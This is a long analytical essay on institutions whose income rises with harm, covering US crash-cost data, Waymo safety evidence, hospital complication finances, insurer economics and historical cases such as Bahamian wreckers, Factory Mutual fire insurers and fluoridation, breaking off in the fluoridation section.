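# When Safer AI Systems Threaten Incumbent Revenue: Resistance and Standards of Safety Evidence

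## Who earns money from accidents, and what driverless cars change

Many institutions earn some of their money from accidents. Hospitals treat the injuries, lawyers argue over who should pay for them, and repair shops fix the damage. Most of this work is honest and necessary, but the income from it rises when more people get hurt, and a technology that prevents injuries reduces it. Such income is harm-linked revenue. An incumbent is an institution that already earns money from the activity a new technology would change. Road traffic in the United States is a good case for studying both because federal researchers have estimated the cost of nearly every part of a crash, and driverless cars now carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities. The largest operator of these cars says that they prevent crashes.

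### The payments after one crash

Suppose two cars collide at a city junction and one driver breaks a thigh bone. Crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal), and a fracture like this typically gets a 3. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) calculated the average lifetime cost of an injury of each grade, in 2019 dollars, in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency.

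When a car accident causes a grade 3 injury, the ambulance, police and sometimes fire services cost an average of $486 per injured person. Medical care, including surgery and sometimes months of rehabilitation, averages $69,345. The driver hires an injury lawyer, who in the United States usually takes a share of the settlement instead of an hourly fee, and legal and court costs average $27,714. An insurer pays many of these bills and also employs people to examine the claim, negotiate over it and sometimes fight it, which adds $28,698. A tow operator charges for hauling the cars and for each day of storage, and a repair shop fixes them unless the damage is so bad that the insurer pays for a replacement. Property damage averages $17,835.

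| Type of cost | Main recipients | One grade 3 injury | All US crashes in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | Ambulance, police and fire services | $486 | $1.3 billion |
| Medical care | Hospitals, doctors, rehabilitation clinics | $69,345 | $30.9 billion |
| Legal costs | Lawyers and courts | $27,714 | $16.7 billion |
| Insurance administration | Insurers and their claims staff | $28,698 | $29.5 billion |
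| Property damage | Repair shops, parts makers, car sellers | $17,835 | $115.3 billion |

The five items for the single injury add up to about $144,000, roughly half of its full economic cost of $280,726. Nobody receives nearly all of the rest as income, because it is the value of work the driver can no longer do, on the job or at home.

The national column has different proportions because most crashes damage cars and hurt nobody. Injuries of grade 3 and above, including deaths, make up less than 5% of all the injuries that Blincoe and colleagues count. Yet they account for about two-thirds of the legal costs, a little over half of the medical costs, and only 3% of the property damage. A technology that prevented only the worst crashes would therefore take substantial revenue from lawyers and trauma surgeons and almost none from body shops, while one that prevented only low-speed bumps in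 traffic would do the opposite. Medical revenue also doesn't always rise with severity. A death brings in less of it on average ($17,289) than a broken thigh, because many victims die before they can receive much treatment, but the legal costs of a death are far higher ($138,025).

Hospitals have a moderate financial stake in car accidents overall, but some departments depend on them heavily. *The Impact Of Self-Driving Cars On Healthcare* (Krishnan, 2026), which its author calls a thought experiment, estimates that motor vehicle accidents account for about 22% of the cost of inpatient trauma care but only 14.5% of the visits. Without these accidents, trauma units would mostly treat older people after falls, and Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for the elderly, would pay for their care. Medicare generally pays hospitals less than private insurers do, so trauma units would have fewer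 patients and earn less from each on average. Some rehabilitation centres depend on crashes far more. In one study that Krishnan cites, covering several brain injury centres, 56% of patients had been in motor vehicle accidents. Medicare would save about $4.2 billion, but this is only half a percent of its spending, so the savings would be less noticeable than the losses at a hospital that relies on crash patients.

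The number of crashes behind these payments is already falling. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths on US roads in 2025, down 6.7% from 39,254 the year before, or 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. The decline slowed in the first half of 2026, with an estimated 16,750 deaths against 17,175 a year earlier, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. CollisionWeek told repair shop owners in *NHTSA Projects 6.7% Drop in Traffic Deaths in 2025, Reaching Prepandemic Levels* (2026) that lower crash volumes affect their work.

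Blincoe and colleagues estimate that private insurers covered about 54% of the $339.8 billion that crashes cost in 2019, or some $183 billion. The victims themselves bore 23% and governments 9%. Others, including charities, health care providers and motorists stuck in the resulting traffic jams, bore the rest. Insurers recover their share through premiums. Premiums for Americans' private car policies totaled $369.6 billion in 2025, according to CollisionWeek's *Progressive Closes Gap with State Farm* (2026), which uses the state insurance commissioners' data. Those premiums also cover losses such as theft and hail, so subtracting the $183 billion from them does not give insurers' profit.

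### What a driverless car is, and who runs them

A driverless car drives itself without human supervision under set conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city. SAE International, the engineering body whose levels of automation most of the industry uses, classes this as Level 4. Driver assistance is Level 2 and includes General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, which anyone can buy. These systems steer and brake, but the person in the driver's seat must stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 3 car needs no constant supervision in specified conditions, but someone must sit behind the wheel and respond when the system alerts them. Level 3 cars are very rare, and Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere in any conditions, do not exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety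 (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund.

Evidence about the safety of Level 2 cars is of little use for judging Level 4 cars, and vice versa. Watching a machine drive is monotonous, and IIHS warns that people at Level 2 lose attention or trust the system too much. Their mistakes contribute to the Level 2 crash record along with the machine's, whereas the machine and the company that operates it are responsible for the Level 4 record.

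Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest operator in the United States. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a robotaxi service (a taxi service with driverless cars) to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 it had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo admits riders gradually when it enters a new city, and it lifted that restriction in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on October 14 (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Hubbard adds that nearly half the miles carry no passenger. Empty miles affect profits, and they also affect injury statistics because an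 empty car has no occupants who could be injured.

Tesla, the most visible rival, sells driver assistance to private owners and runs a Robotaxi service in Austin. In August 2026, the Austin cars appeared to be operating without human supervisors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Two months later, the fleet covered more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week. Elon Musk declared victory, but Waymo still drove about seven times as far each week nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Amazon's subsidiary Zoox runs a smaller fleet. Uber plans a robotaxi service with the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro. In June 2026, the partners expected to start in the San Francisco Bay Area later that year and in Houston by mid-2027 (Gil, 2026, *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*).

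Driverless cars still account for a tiny share of traffic. Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's quarterly figures, which means they cover Waymo's lifetime distance roughly every 43 minutes. Driverless cars can have had almost no part in the recent fall in road deaths, and no hospital or law firm has yet lost much income to them. How much incumbents lose in the future will depend on whether the cars are in fact safer and how widely they spread, and it will vary by trade. Repair work may shrink by less than the number of crashes, because driverless cars carry expensive sensors that even a light knock can damage.

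### Why the record is so well documented

The claim that driverless cars are safer than human drivers is easier to check than most claims that an AI system outperforms people. Crashes leave physical evidence, and companies must report them by law. California has required reports from companies testing self-driving cars since 2014, and NHTSA has required them nationally since 2021 through its Standing General Order. These reports can be compared with decades of police records on crashes involving human drivers.

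The law requires companies to report their crashes but not the miles they drive, and without the mileage nobody can tell whether fifty crashes are many or few. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage and the identification numbers of the federal crash reports behind its results, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. IIHS made its own calculation and found 68% fewer crashes per mile than among human drivers in the same places, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It could not do this for any other company because none had released its mileage. The claim that driverless cars are safer than human drivers therefore applies only to Waymo's cars for now, and it depends on data that Waymo could stop publishing at any time. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called the results evidence of safety on a limited scale and said that the current data collection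 system is too weak to monitor a large expansion.

### Crash rates and human benchmarks

A crash rate is the number of crashes of a stated kind divided by the miles driven, usually expressed per million miles. A human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers in comparable places and conditions. In an invented example, a driverless fleet drives 2 million miles in a city and has 6 crashes in which someone gets hurt, a rate of 3 per million miles. Human drivers in the same city drive 500 million miles and have 2,500 such crashes, a rate of 5 per million. The fleet's rate is 40% below the benchmark. The raw counts, 6 and 2,500, are useless on their own because they mostly reflect how much more the humans drove.

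This comparison can mislead if the result is due to luck or the benchmark is wrong. At the human rate, the fleet would have had 10 crashes on average over its 2 million miles. Luck alone would bring that down to 6 or fewer about one time in eight, which is too often to rule luck out. More miles would settle that question, but they would not correct a wrong benchmark. If the fleet drove only in quiet suburbs, where human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles, its crash rate would be 50% higher than theirs.

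Real benchmarks differ at least as much as these invented ones. Waymo's published human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The company's researchers start from police records of passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to account for them. There is a sensible reason for each step, but each one also changes the result, and the researchers who choose the steps work for Waymo, which earns money from the rides.

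### Two questions about money and evidence

The sums above show who would have a motive to resist technology that makes people safer, but not whether anyone acts on it. Car insurers are an awkward case for the theory that institutions resist such technology when it threatens their income. Their premiums would presumably shrink if crashes became rare, yet the institute they fund produced the finding most useful to Waymo. Trial lawyers and drivers' unions do lobby over driverless-car laws, but taxi drivers would lose the same wages to driverless cars that were no safer than humans, so those wages are not harm-linked revenue.

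It is also hard to judge the evidence when the seller of a technology and its opponents both have money at stake. Waymo gains if the public believes its crash rates, and it supplies the mileage used to calculate every one of them. Some of the people best placed to find fault with those rates earn more if the cars stay off the road. Excluding all evidence that an interested party had a hand in would leave almost no data on driverless cars, since even the IIHS study needed Waymo's mileage. The parties' claims also conflict, so a regulator can't accept them all. To decide whether the cars may operate in a city, the regulator needs a way to test the figures regardless of who supplied them.

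## Revenue that rises with harm, and how to measure it

The exact measure of harm-linked revenue is the change in an institution's net income when one more injury occurs and everything else stays the same. Revenue alone is a poor guide, because treating a patient or repairing a car also costs money. A hospital that receives $30,000 for treating a broken leg and spends an additional $35,000 to do so would have been better off without the patient. Three amounts determine the change:

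*change in net income = extra revenue − extra costs − margin lost on displaced work*

The work that harm displaces is easy to overlook. A repair shop with an idle bay keeps the whole margin on the next damaged car, but a shop with a three-week queue may gain nothing, because that car takes the place of another paying job. If the total effect of harm on an institution's earnings is negative, it earns more when people are safer. Whether harm raises or lowers earnings can therefore differ between two shops on the same street, or for one institution between this year and the next ten years.

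### Similar interests that do not depend on injuries

Companies also oppose safer technology for financial reasons unrelated to income from injuries. One way to tell the reasons apart is to imagine that injuries halved overnight but everyone kept buying the same things from the same sellers. An institution with harm-linked revenue would lose money.

A cigarette company sells a harmful product, but it earns its money when a smoker buys the pack and receives nothing when the smoker gets lung cancer. It would probably benefit from harmless cigarettes, since its customers would live longer. It has a motive to dispute evidence of harm because the evidence reduces sales.

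Some incumbents would lose revenue because a machine could do their work, whether or not it was safer. Berkshire Hathaway, the holding company that Warren Buffett ran for decades, owns both a freight railway and the car insurer Geico, and Fortune (2017) reported Buffett's view that driverless trucks threatened both businesses. The railway would lose freight to cheaper trucks even if those trucks crashed as often as today's. Geico's premiums depend on how much crashes cost, so it would lose revenue because driving became safer.

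A seller of a rival safety device is a less clear-cut case. A company that makes blind-spot warning systems for human drivers loses sales when its customers switch to driverless cars, but it earns nothing directly from crashes. Its revenue still depends on harm indirectly, because people buy more warning systems when they fear crashes. An airbag maker's revenue depends on harm both directly and indirectly, because it sells airbags for new cars and replacements for those that deploy in crashes.

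### What a complication earns a hospital

Measuring revenue that rises with harm requires an institution's internal accounts, which outsiders rarely see. The best-known measurement comes from surgery. In *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances* (2013, in the medical journal JAMA), Eappen, Lane and colleagues used the accounts of Texas Health Resources, a nonprofit system of 12 hospitals. They checked 34,256 surgical discharges from 2010 for ten major complications, including wound infections, sepsis, strokes and pneumonia. Of these patients, 1,820, or 5.3%, had at least one complication.

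They calculated each patient's contribution margin, which is the revenue from the case minus the costs that vary with it, such as drugs and supplies. The margin does not subtract overhead, such as the building, which the hospital pays for whether or not a wound becomes infected.

| Who pays | Share of patients | Margin without complications | Margin with complications | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
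| Private insurers | 40% | $16,936 | $55,953 | +$39,017 |
| Medicare | 45% | $1,880 | $3,629 | +$1,749 |
| All payers together | 100% | $7,642 | $15,726 | +$8,084 |

The private figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of $20,069 to $50,394. Even the bottom of that range is more than six times the top of the Medicare range ($3,287).

Complications lowered the margin for patients who paid for themselves and for those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. According to D Magazine, the system lost $2,500 on a Medicaid patient with complications, before overhead. Hospitals that mainly treat such patients could therefore gain financially from preventing complications.

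The differences come from the payment rules. Medicare pays a fixed sum for each category of case, and a complication can move the patient into a better-paid category. An insurer that pays by the day pays more when the patient stays longer. PNHP's *Public and private payment of hospital complications* quotes an editorial in which the economist Uwe Reinhardt suggested that Medicare was the smarter payer, since it had largely avoided rewarding hospitals for avoidable mistakes. PNHP is a group of doctors that campaigns for a single public insurer.

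The figures come from one hospital system in one year, although its mix of payers was close to the average American hospital's, according to Infection Control Today's *Study Examines Relationship Between Occurrence of Surgical Complications and Hospital Finances* (2013). Patients who develop complications are also often sicker beforehand, and might have brought in more revenue anyway. Eappen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, but only for those in the records. Medical Xpress' *Patients with surgical complications provide greater hospital profit-margins* (2013) discloses that the hospital system and the Boston Consulting Group funded the research. A hospital system might well want insurers to change how they pay, but it had little to gain from telling the public that it earned more when surgery went wrong.

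### One hundred prevented complications

Suppose a hospital prevents 100 complications, 40 in privately insured patients and 60 in Medicare patients. At the margins above, it loses 40 × $39,017 from the private cases and 60 × $1,749 from the Medicare cases, about $1.67 million in total. This doesn't include the cost of the prevention programme.

The loss depends heavily on how patients are insured. At the all-payer average of $8,084 per complication, preventing 100 complications would cost a hospital only about $808,000. This lower average suggests that far fewer than 40% of the complications in the Texas hospitals occurred in privately insured patients.

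Both sums assume that the beds stay empty after the healthier patients go home. Eappen and colleagues did not estimate what refilled beds would earn, and wrote that only a small percentage of hospitals operate at full capacity. *Why surgical complications may actually hurt profits despite what you've just read* (2013), a post on a hospital infection blog, argues that counting this revenue could reverse the result. The median stay in the study was 14 days for patients with a complication and 3 days for those without. The post questions whether hospitals with many surgical patients would leave those beds empty for almost two weeks.

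Preventing 100 complications would free about 1,100 bed-days, enough for 366 patients who stay three days each. If these patients have the same 40:60 mix of insurance and no complications, the average margin is about $7,900 per patient.

| New patients in the freed beds | Margin from new patients | Net effect on the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$1.67 million |
| 100 | $0.79 million | −$0.88 million |
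| 211 | $1.67 million | about zero |
| 366 | $2.89 million | +$1.23 million |

The hospital must fill 58% of the freed bed-days to break even. The blog post's threshold is lower, at one new patient per prevented complication. That is roughly right for the average across all payers, where a complication adds $8,084 and an ordinary patient brings in $7,642, but a hospital where many complications occur in privately insured patients needs about two new patients for each one prevented.

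Whether a hospital gains or loses financially from preventing complications therefore depends on its spare capacity. A hospital with a waiting list and enough surgeons to work through it gains, while one that already has empty beds loses. Krupka, Sandberg and Weeks recommended in *The impact on hospitals of reducing surgical complications* (2012) that hospitals ask insurers for higher payments to make up for such losses. They considered this especially important for hospitals whose surgical volumes were not growing, according to MedCity News.

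### Later studies and the treatment of overhead

Most later studies seem to contradict Eappen and colleagues. In *The impact of complications following open colectomy on hospital finances*, Flynn, Speck and colleagues (2014) reviewed 276 bowel operations at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania and calculated what Medicare would have paid for each. They found that a complication turned an average profit of $131 into a loss of $12,528, and concluded that hospitals have a financial incentive to prevent complications.

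Haidar, Vazquez and Medic (2023), in *Impact of surgical complications on hospital costs and revenues*, adapted the Texas study's definitions to 74,103 Medicare claims from 2016 to 2020. Complications raised payments by $18,022 and costs by $23,199, leaving hospitals $5,177 worse off for each patient who had them. The gap was $5,006 when they compared patients of similar age and health.

These studies measure total margin, which counts a share of the overhead as part of each patient's cost. Eappen and colleagues reported total margin too, and it also fell when complications occurred, by $7,435. The table's extra costs for Eappen and colleagues come from a summary by 2 Minute Medicine. The first payment figure and Flynn and colleagues' contribution margin are calculated from the other numbers.

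| Average change with a complication | Eappen and colleagues | Flynn and colleagues | Haidar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the hospital | about +$30,400 | +$12,420 | +$18,022 |
| Variable costs | +$22,298 | +$9,313 | not reported |
| All costs, including overhead | +$37,917 | +$25,079 | +$23,199 |
| Contribution margin | +$8,084 | +$3,107 | not reported |
| Total margin | −$7,435 | −$12,659 | −$5,177 |

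The Pennsylvania data, like the Texas data, show a positive contribution margin. Even at Medicare rates, the extra payment exceeded the extra variable cost by about $3,100. The claims data do not separate variable costs from overhead, but they would also show a positive contribution margin if less than 78% of the extra cost was variable. The variable share was 59% in Texas and 37% in Pennsylvania.

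Researchers at the University of Michigan examined 5,120 surgical episodes and found that complications reduced profits. According to RevCycleIntelligence, this differs from the Texas result again because of accounting, since a contribution margin leaves out fixed costs.

The right margin to use depends on what the hospital can do with the time it saves. In Pennsylvania, complications roughly doubled the average stay and also the overhead charged to the patient, which rose from about $14,500 to $30,200. But the hospital's bill for its building did not change when one patient stayed another week, so contribution margin is the better measure for one more injury in a hospital with spare beds. If complications fall for years, the hospital can close a ward or use it for other patients, and total margin becomes more informative. This may happen quickly, since a retired hospital finance chief cited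 in the blog post suggested that hospitals soon take unused beds out of service.

Some of the researchers on the other side also had a financial interest. Haidar, Vazquez and Medic work for Philips, which makes patient monitors. In *Impact of postsurgical complications on hospital costs and margins*, Lavender, Mythen and colleagues (2015) used data from 303,432 Medicare patients to estimate that avoiding a complication would improve a hospital's margin by $1,870. Several of them worked for the device maker Edwards Lifesciences or a consulting firm. Device makers can sell more equipment if hospitals believe that preventing complications is profitable. This is no reason to discard the researchers' figures, which agree in direction with the total margin in Texas.

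None of these Medicare studies tests the $39,017 figure for private insurance, the largest and most widely reported number in the original paper. It remains an estimate from a single hospital system. Medicare's rules also differ from private insurers', including its refusal to pay extra for some complications. The finding that holds up best is that complications can raise a hospital's net income in the short run when it has empty beds and the payer is generous.

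### Why insurers are a hard case

An insurer's interest in safety depends on the time horizon. One more crash this month costs it money, because it has to pay the claim and has already set the premium. But if crashes stay frequent for years, it can charge everyone more and earn a margin on a larger total of premiums. The same is true of fire insurers.

Suppose an insurer collects $1,000 million a year in premiums, pays $700 million in claims and spends $260 million on staff and other expenses. Its combined ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims and expenses, is 96%. Progressive, one of the largest American car insurers, aims for the same ratio, according to Insurance Business' *Progressive posts strong results amid leadership shift*. A new technology then halves the claims. Competition eventually pushes premiums down until the ratio returns to 96%, and expenses shrink in proportion.

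| $ million a year | Before | Half the claims, old premiums | Half the claims, new premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Claims | 700 | 350 | 350 |
| Expenses | 260 | 260 | 130 |
| Profit | 40 | 390 | 20 |

The insurer first gains $350 million a year and then, once premiums fall, earns $20 million a year less than before. If premiums take a year to adjust, the temporary gain covers more than 17 years of the later shortfall, ignoring interest. If rivals cut their prices at once, the insurer gets only the shortfall. The example also leaves out the income insurers earn by investing premiums before they pay claims, which would shrink as premiums fell.

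A similar adjustment took place in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with driverless cars. *Auto premiums ease as personal auto profitability hits post-pandemic high* (Recamara, 2026) reports that American car insurers' profitability reached its highest level since the pandemic and premiums eased, although New Jersey and Michigan did not follow the trend.

Insurers could also lose revenue for reasons unrelated to harm. If people sell their cars and take robotaxis, they no longer need personal car insurance, even if robotaxis crash as often as the cars they replace. The robotaxi operator may buy insurance from another company or bear the risk itself. An insurer could therefore oppose robotaxis whatever their safety record.

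### What car insurers have said about automated driving

When asked in 2024 how Geico would fare if the technology cut accidents, Buffett said a 50% reduction would be good for society and bad for insurance companies' volume (Levin, 2024).

At the next annual meeting, in May 2025, Buffett gave a reason to doubt that safer driving must shrink the car insurance market. Deaths had fallen from roughly six per 100 million miles in 1950 to a little over one, yet a policy that cost about $40 then could now easily cost $2,000, according to a transcript on the website valley.town. General inflation explains perhaps a quarter of that fiftyfold increase. The comparison is also an imperfect guide to driverless cars, because seat belts and airbags saved lives without preventing crashes. Insurers still had to pay for damaged cars and for treating people who would once have died. Driverless cars are supposed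 to prevent the crashes, which would remove those claims as well.

In 2026 insurers disagreed about how soon to act on the evidence. One company began charging half price for the miles a Tesla drives itself (Phillips, September 2026, *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile a Tesla Drives Itself*). The discount is a bet on driver assistance rather than driverless cars, but it shows how one insurer's interest can differ from the industry's. A company that charges less for safer miles before its rivals do can take their customers, even if the whole market later shrinks.

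NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, was more cautious. It responded to the IIHS findings on Waymo in July by saying that insurers still needed credible claims data before they could price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). It wanted evidence on how often claims occur, how large they are, what causes them and what repairs cost. These are reasonable requests from an insurer, given how expensive the cars' sensors are. Waiting for the data also keeps premiums higher in the meantime, and we can't tell from the request alone which consideration mattered more.

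The long-run loss may be too distant to influence many decisions today. The consulting firm Milliman (2026) expects highly automated cars to have only a limited effect on American car insurers' business by 2035.

### A financial interest is not yet resistance

The Texas hospitals stood to lose money by preventing complications, at least as measured by contribution margin, but they tried to prevent them anyway. In January 2011, more than two years before the JAMA study appeared, Texas Health Resources introduced a surgical safety programme with a customised checklist in 12 hospitals. It had designed the programme with Atul Gawande, a surgeon and co-author of the study. In D Magazine, the system's chief clinical officer, Dan Varga, acknowledged that people called such work "demand destruction" and said that patients expected it of the hospitals.

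In KPBS's *Quality Conundrum* (2013), Gawande reported never having seen a hospital actively try to cause complications for profit, but having seen many that failed to invest in reducing risk the way other industries do. This can happen without anyone intending harm, as when a manager with a limited budget chooses a new scanner that brings in revenue over a safety programme that reduces revenue.

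Slow adoption does not prove that this is what happened, because hospitals also postpone changes when staff are overworked or doubt that a method will help. A better test would compare hospitals with different payers. If money is the main obstacle, hospitals with many Medicaid patients, which lose money on complications, should adopt prevention sooner than similar hospitals with many privately insured patients. The comparison would have to account for hospital budgets, because hospitals that serve poorer patients may have less to spend on prevention even when it would pay for itself.

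## Does such revenue lead to resistance? Four historical cases

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a hospital neglects prevention for financial reasons or because it is short of staff, but open opposition to a safety measure is easier to recognise. Shipwreck salvagers, fire insurers, dentists and US state governments have all earned income that a safer technology or product could reduce, and they did not all respond the same way.

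### Wreckers and the Hope Town lighthouse

In the nineteenth century, many ships bound for the Gulf of Mexico sailed through the channels of the Bahamas, among reefs that their charts sometimes misplaced. Wreckers patrolled these waters looking for ships in trouble. When one ran aground, they took off the passengers and cargo, carried the goods to the capital, Nassau, for auction, and received a share of the proceeds.

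In 1856 the colony had 302 licensed wrecking vessels and 2,679 licensed men, about 10% of its 27,000 residents, according to *Wrecking*, a 2025 newspaper column by Wiberg. If adult men made up a quarter of the population, roughly two in five of them were wreckers. *Wrecked Emigrant Ships in The Bahamas* (Lawlor, 2021) reports that wrecked goods accounted for 18% of Bahamian imports by value in 1850 and 33% in 1852. By 1856 they were worth £96,304, more than half of all imports. Wreckers usually kept 40% to 60% of the value, or £14 to £22 that year for each licensed man.

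This was a modest living, but the islands offered few others. In a report transcribed in Bahamianology's *He is a grumbler and a gossip*, the colony's governor, Charles Bayley, called wrecks "the great and constant element of our trade and revenue". The London newspaper that printed the report in 1861 added that neither farming nor manufacturing paid nearly as well. The colonial government also had a stake, since it normally charged 15% customs duty on salvaged goods.

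The wreckers' income depended on the loss of ships, not on injuries to the people aboard, so they could risk their lives for strangers and still have a financial reason to want ships to keep running aground. In May 1853 the captain of the *William and Mary* abandoned about 200 emigrants on his sinking ship and reported them dead. A Bahamian wrecker, Robert Sands, found them, ignored the cargo and filled his schooner with women and children. His crew and another wrecking crew saved about 160 people. Sands later asked the government for £131 to cover wages and expenses, and a British lifeboat charity awarded him a silver medal.

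In 1864 Britain completed a lighthouse that directly threatened that income, on Elbow Cay in the Abaco islands, next to the wrecking settlement of Hope Town. The weaker sources give more dramatic accounts of how residents obstructed it. *Elbow Reef Lighthouse*, a page on the Bahamas tourism website, states as fact that residents sank a barge carrying building materials. Hope Town Museum's *1864* reports that many residents refused to give the builders fresh water, and repeats a story that a few men rowed over one night and sank the supply boats. Neither gives a source.

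Lawlor, a past president of the Bahamas Historical Society, describes anger but no sabotage. He writes that the people of Harbour Island and Abaco were "very incensed" about the lighthouse and condemned its keeper for preventing wrecks. He cites a local history he co-wrote in 2008, not a document from the period. *The Bahamas in International Intrigue* (Lawlor, 2018), which draws heavily on Colonial Office letters, dates the lighthouse to 1864 and does not mention obstruction.

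British government records document Bahamian resistance to controls on wreckers rather than to the lighthouse. The National Archives' *Board of Trade* catalogue describes 50 files on Bahamian wrecking from 1855 to 1860. Critics accused wreckers of causing wrecks deliberately and of conspiring with ships' captains to defraud insurers. Bayley and the governor before him tried to control the wreckers "against local opposition", and a law of 1858 did not fully solve the problem. The files end four years before the lighthouse opened, so they cannot show whether anyone sank the boats during the last years of construction.

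The sabotage is plausible, but wreckers also attracted legends, most famously that they lured ships onto rocks with false lights. In hundreds of salvage cases at Key West, Florida, no captain of a wrecked ship blamed a false light. The lighthouse story deserves some of the same caution. The anger is reasonably well supported, the refusal of water less so, and the sunken boats are hearsay.

Whatever the residents did, they could not stop the lighthouse, because the decision belonged to Britain, whose interests were different. In 1824, the United States had asked for land in the Bahamas to build lights on. Britain did not want a recent enemy to occupy strategic points in its colony, so it built the lights itself and opened the first two in 1836.

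The wreckers' fears were also premature. The value of salvaged goods taken to Nassau rose from £28,000 in 1865 to a peak of £154,000 in 1870, as shipping recovered from the American Civil War. Wrecking then declined and had almost disappeared by the end of the century. Lighthouses contributed to the decline, but Lawlor also credits better charts, better-trained captains, steamships that did not depend on the wind, and railways that carried goods overland.

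### Fire insurers and Zachariah Allen's mill

Zachariah Allen, a lawyer and inventor, built a woollen mill in Rhode Island in 1822. Textile mills burned often, and he took unusual precautions. He installed a rotary fire pump, riveted hoses and central heating, which removed the need for stoves among the machines. He used thick timbers that burn slowly, and put a fire wall around the room where workers cleaned the raw fibre, because fires often started there. His insurer still would not lower his premium, according to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, a short unsigned biography.

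An invented example shows why an insurer might refuse. Suppose each mill is insured for $50,000. An ordinary mill has a 2% chance of burning down each year, and a well-protected one has a 0.5% chance.

| Per mill, per year | Ordinary mill | Protected mill, ordinary premium | Protected mill, own insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $1,300 | $1,300 | $450 |
| Average claims | $1,000 | $250 | $250 |
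| Expenses | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Left for the insurer | $100 | $850 | $0 |

The insurer earns more from the protected mill as long as the owner keeps paying the ordinary premium, so it has reason to object to the discount but not to the fire pump. Refusing the discount still discourages prevention. If the pump and other precautions cost the owner $400 a year, an $850 discount more than covers them. Without it, the owner pays the full cost and the insurer receives most of the benefit.

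Allen responded by founding the Manufacturers' Mutual Fire Insurance Company with other mill owners in 1835. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, so when claims fall, the savings go to the people who paid for the precautions. The company accepted only factories with lower risks and adequate fire protection, so it could charge less than its competitors.

Such a company is fragile when it is small. If 40 protected mills joined at the rates above, their premiums would provide $10,000 a year for claims. A fire would destroy one of the mills about once every five years and cost $50,000, which equals five years of that money. The company would break even in the long run, but a fire in its first year could bankrupt it. Allen recognised that one mutual could not cover the loss of a whole factory, so he formed a second in 1848 and helped to start others around New England. They became known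 as the Factory Mutuals.

The mutuals could keep premiums low only if the mills stayed safe, so they made regular inspections. Company executives made the first visits, but as membership grew, the mutuals hired engineers to inspect full time. Inspecting many mills taught them how fires start, and this knowledge led the mutuals to create the Factory Mutual Laboratories in 1886. The laboratories tested automatic sprinklers and other fire-protection devices.

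The biography cites no documents and does not name the insurer that refused Allen or give its reasons. The insurer may have been protecting harm-linked revenue, or it may not have known how much a fire pump reduced the risk, since insurers in the 1820s and 1830s had little data on the question. The historian Dalit Baranoff writes in *Fire Insurance in the United States* (2008) that before insurers pooled their data late in the century, their agents set rates from personal knowledge of local conditions. Baranoff also notes that until the late 1830s, most companies concentrated on their home markets, and many states taxed the premiums of out-of-state insurers. Allen therefore had few other companies to turn to.

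Stock insurers, which belong to shareholders rather than policyholders, made up most of the industry. They took up prevention as a group about four decades after Allen. Seventy-five companies formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters in 1866, but its original purpose was to set uniform prices, because competition had pushed premiums too low to cover the occasional fire that destroyed half a city. Members had abandoned the attempt by 1870. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 insurers doing business there, and the city's policyholders recovered only about 40% of what they were owed. A fire in Boston a year later bankrupted another 32 companies.

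After a second attempt to set national prices collapsed, the National Board left prices to local boards of agents in 1877 and concentrated on fire prevention and statistics. The local boards inspected buildings, and some adopted a schedule that charged owners more for defects such as missing fire doors and less for improvements, the kind of discount Allen had wanted. In 1896 insurers helped found the National Fire Protection Association, which wrote a common standard for installing sprinklers.

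The stock insurers' change looks more like a response to huge losses than to competition from the mutuals, which Baranoff's history of this period does not mention. The local boards were also cartels that fixed minimum prices and shut out agents who undercut them. This arrangement made insurers more willing to pay for safety, but it also let them keep more of the savings, because premiums could take longer to fall after claims did. Customers noticed the higher prices, and 19 states had passed laws against such agreements by 1906.

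### Dentists and fluoridated water

Fluoride in drinking water reduces tooth decay, and treating decay was once the core of a dentist's work. In 1945, Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add fluoride to its water. Early trials found that decay fell by 50% to 70%, though later studies found smaller effects and a few found none. In large towns, fluoridation cost about 50 cents per person per year around 2001, far less than a filling.

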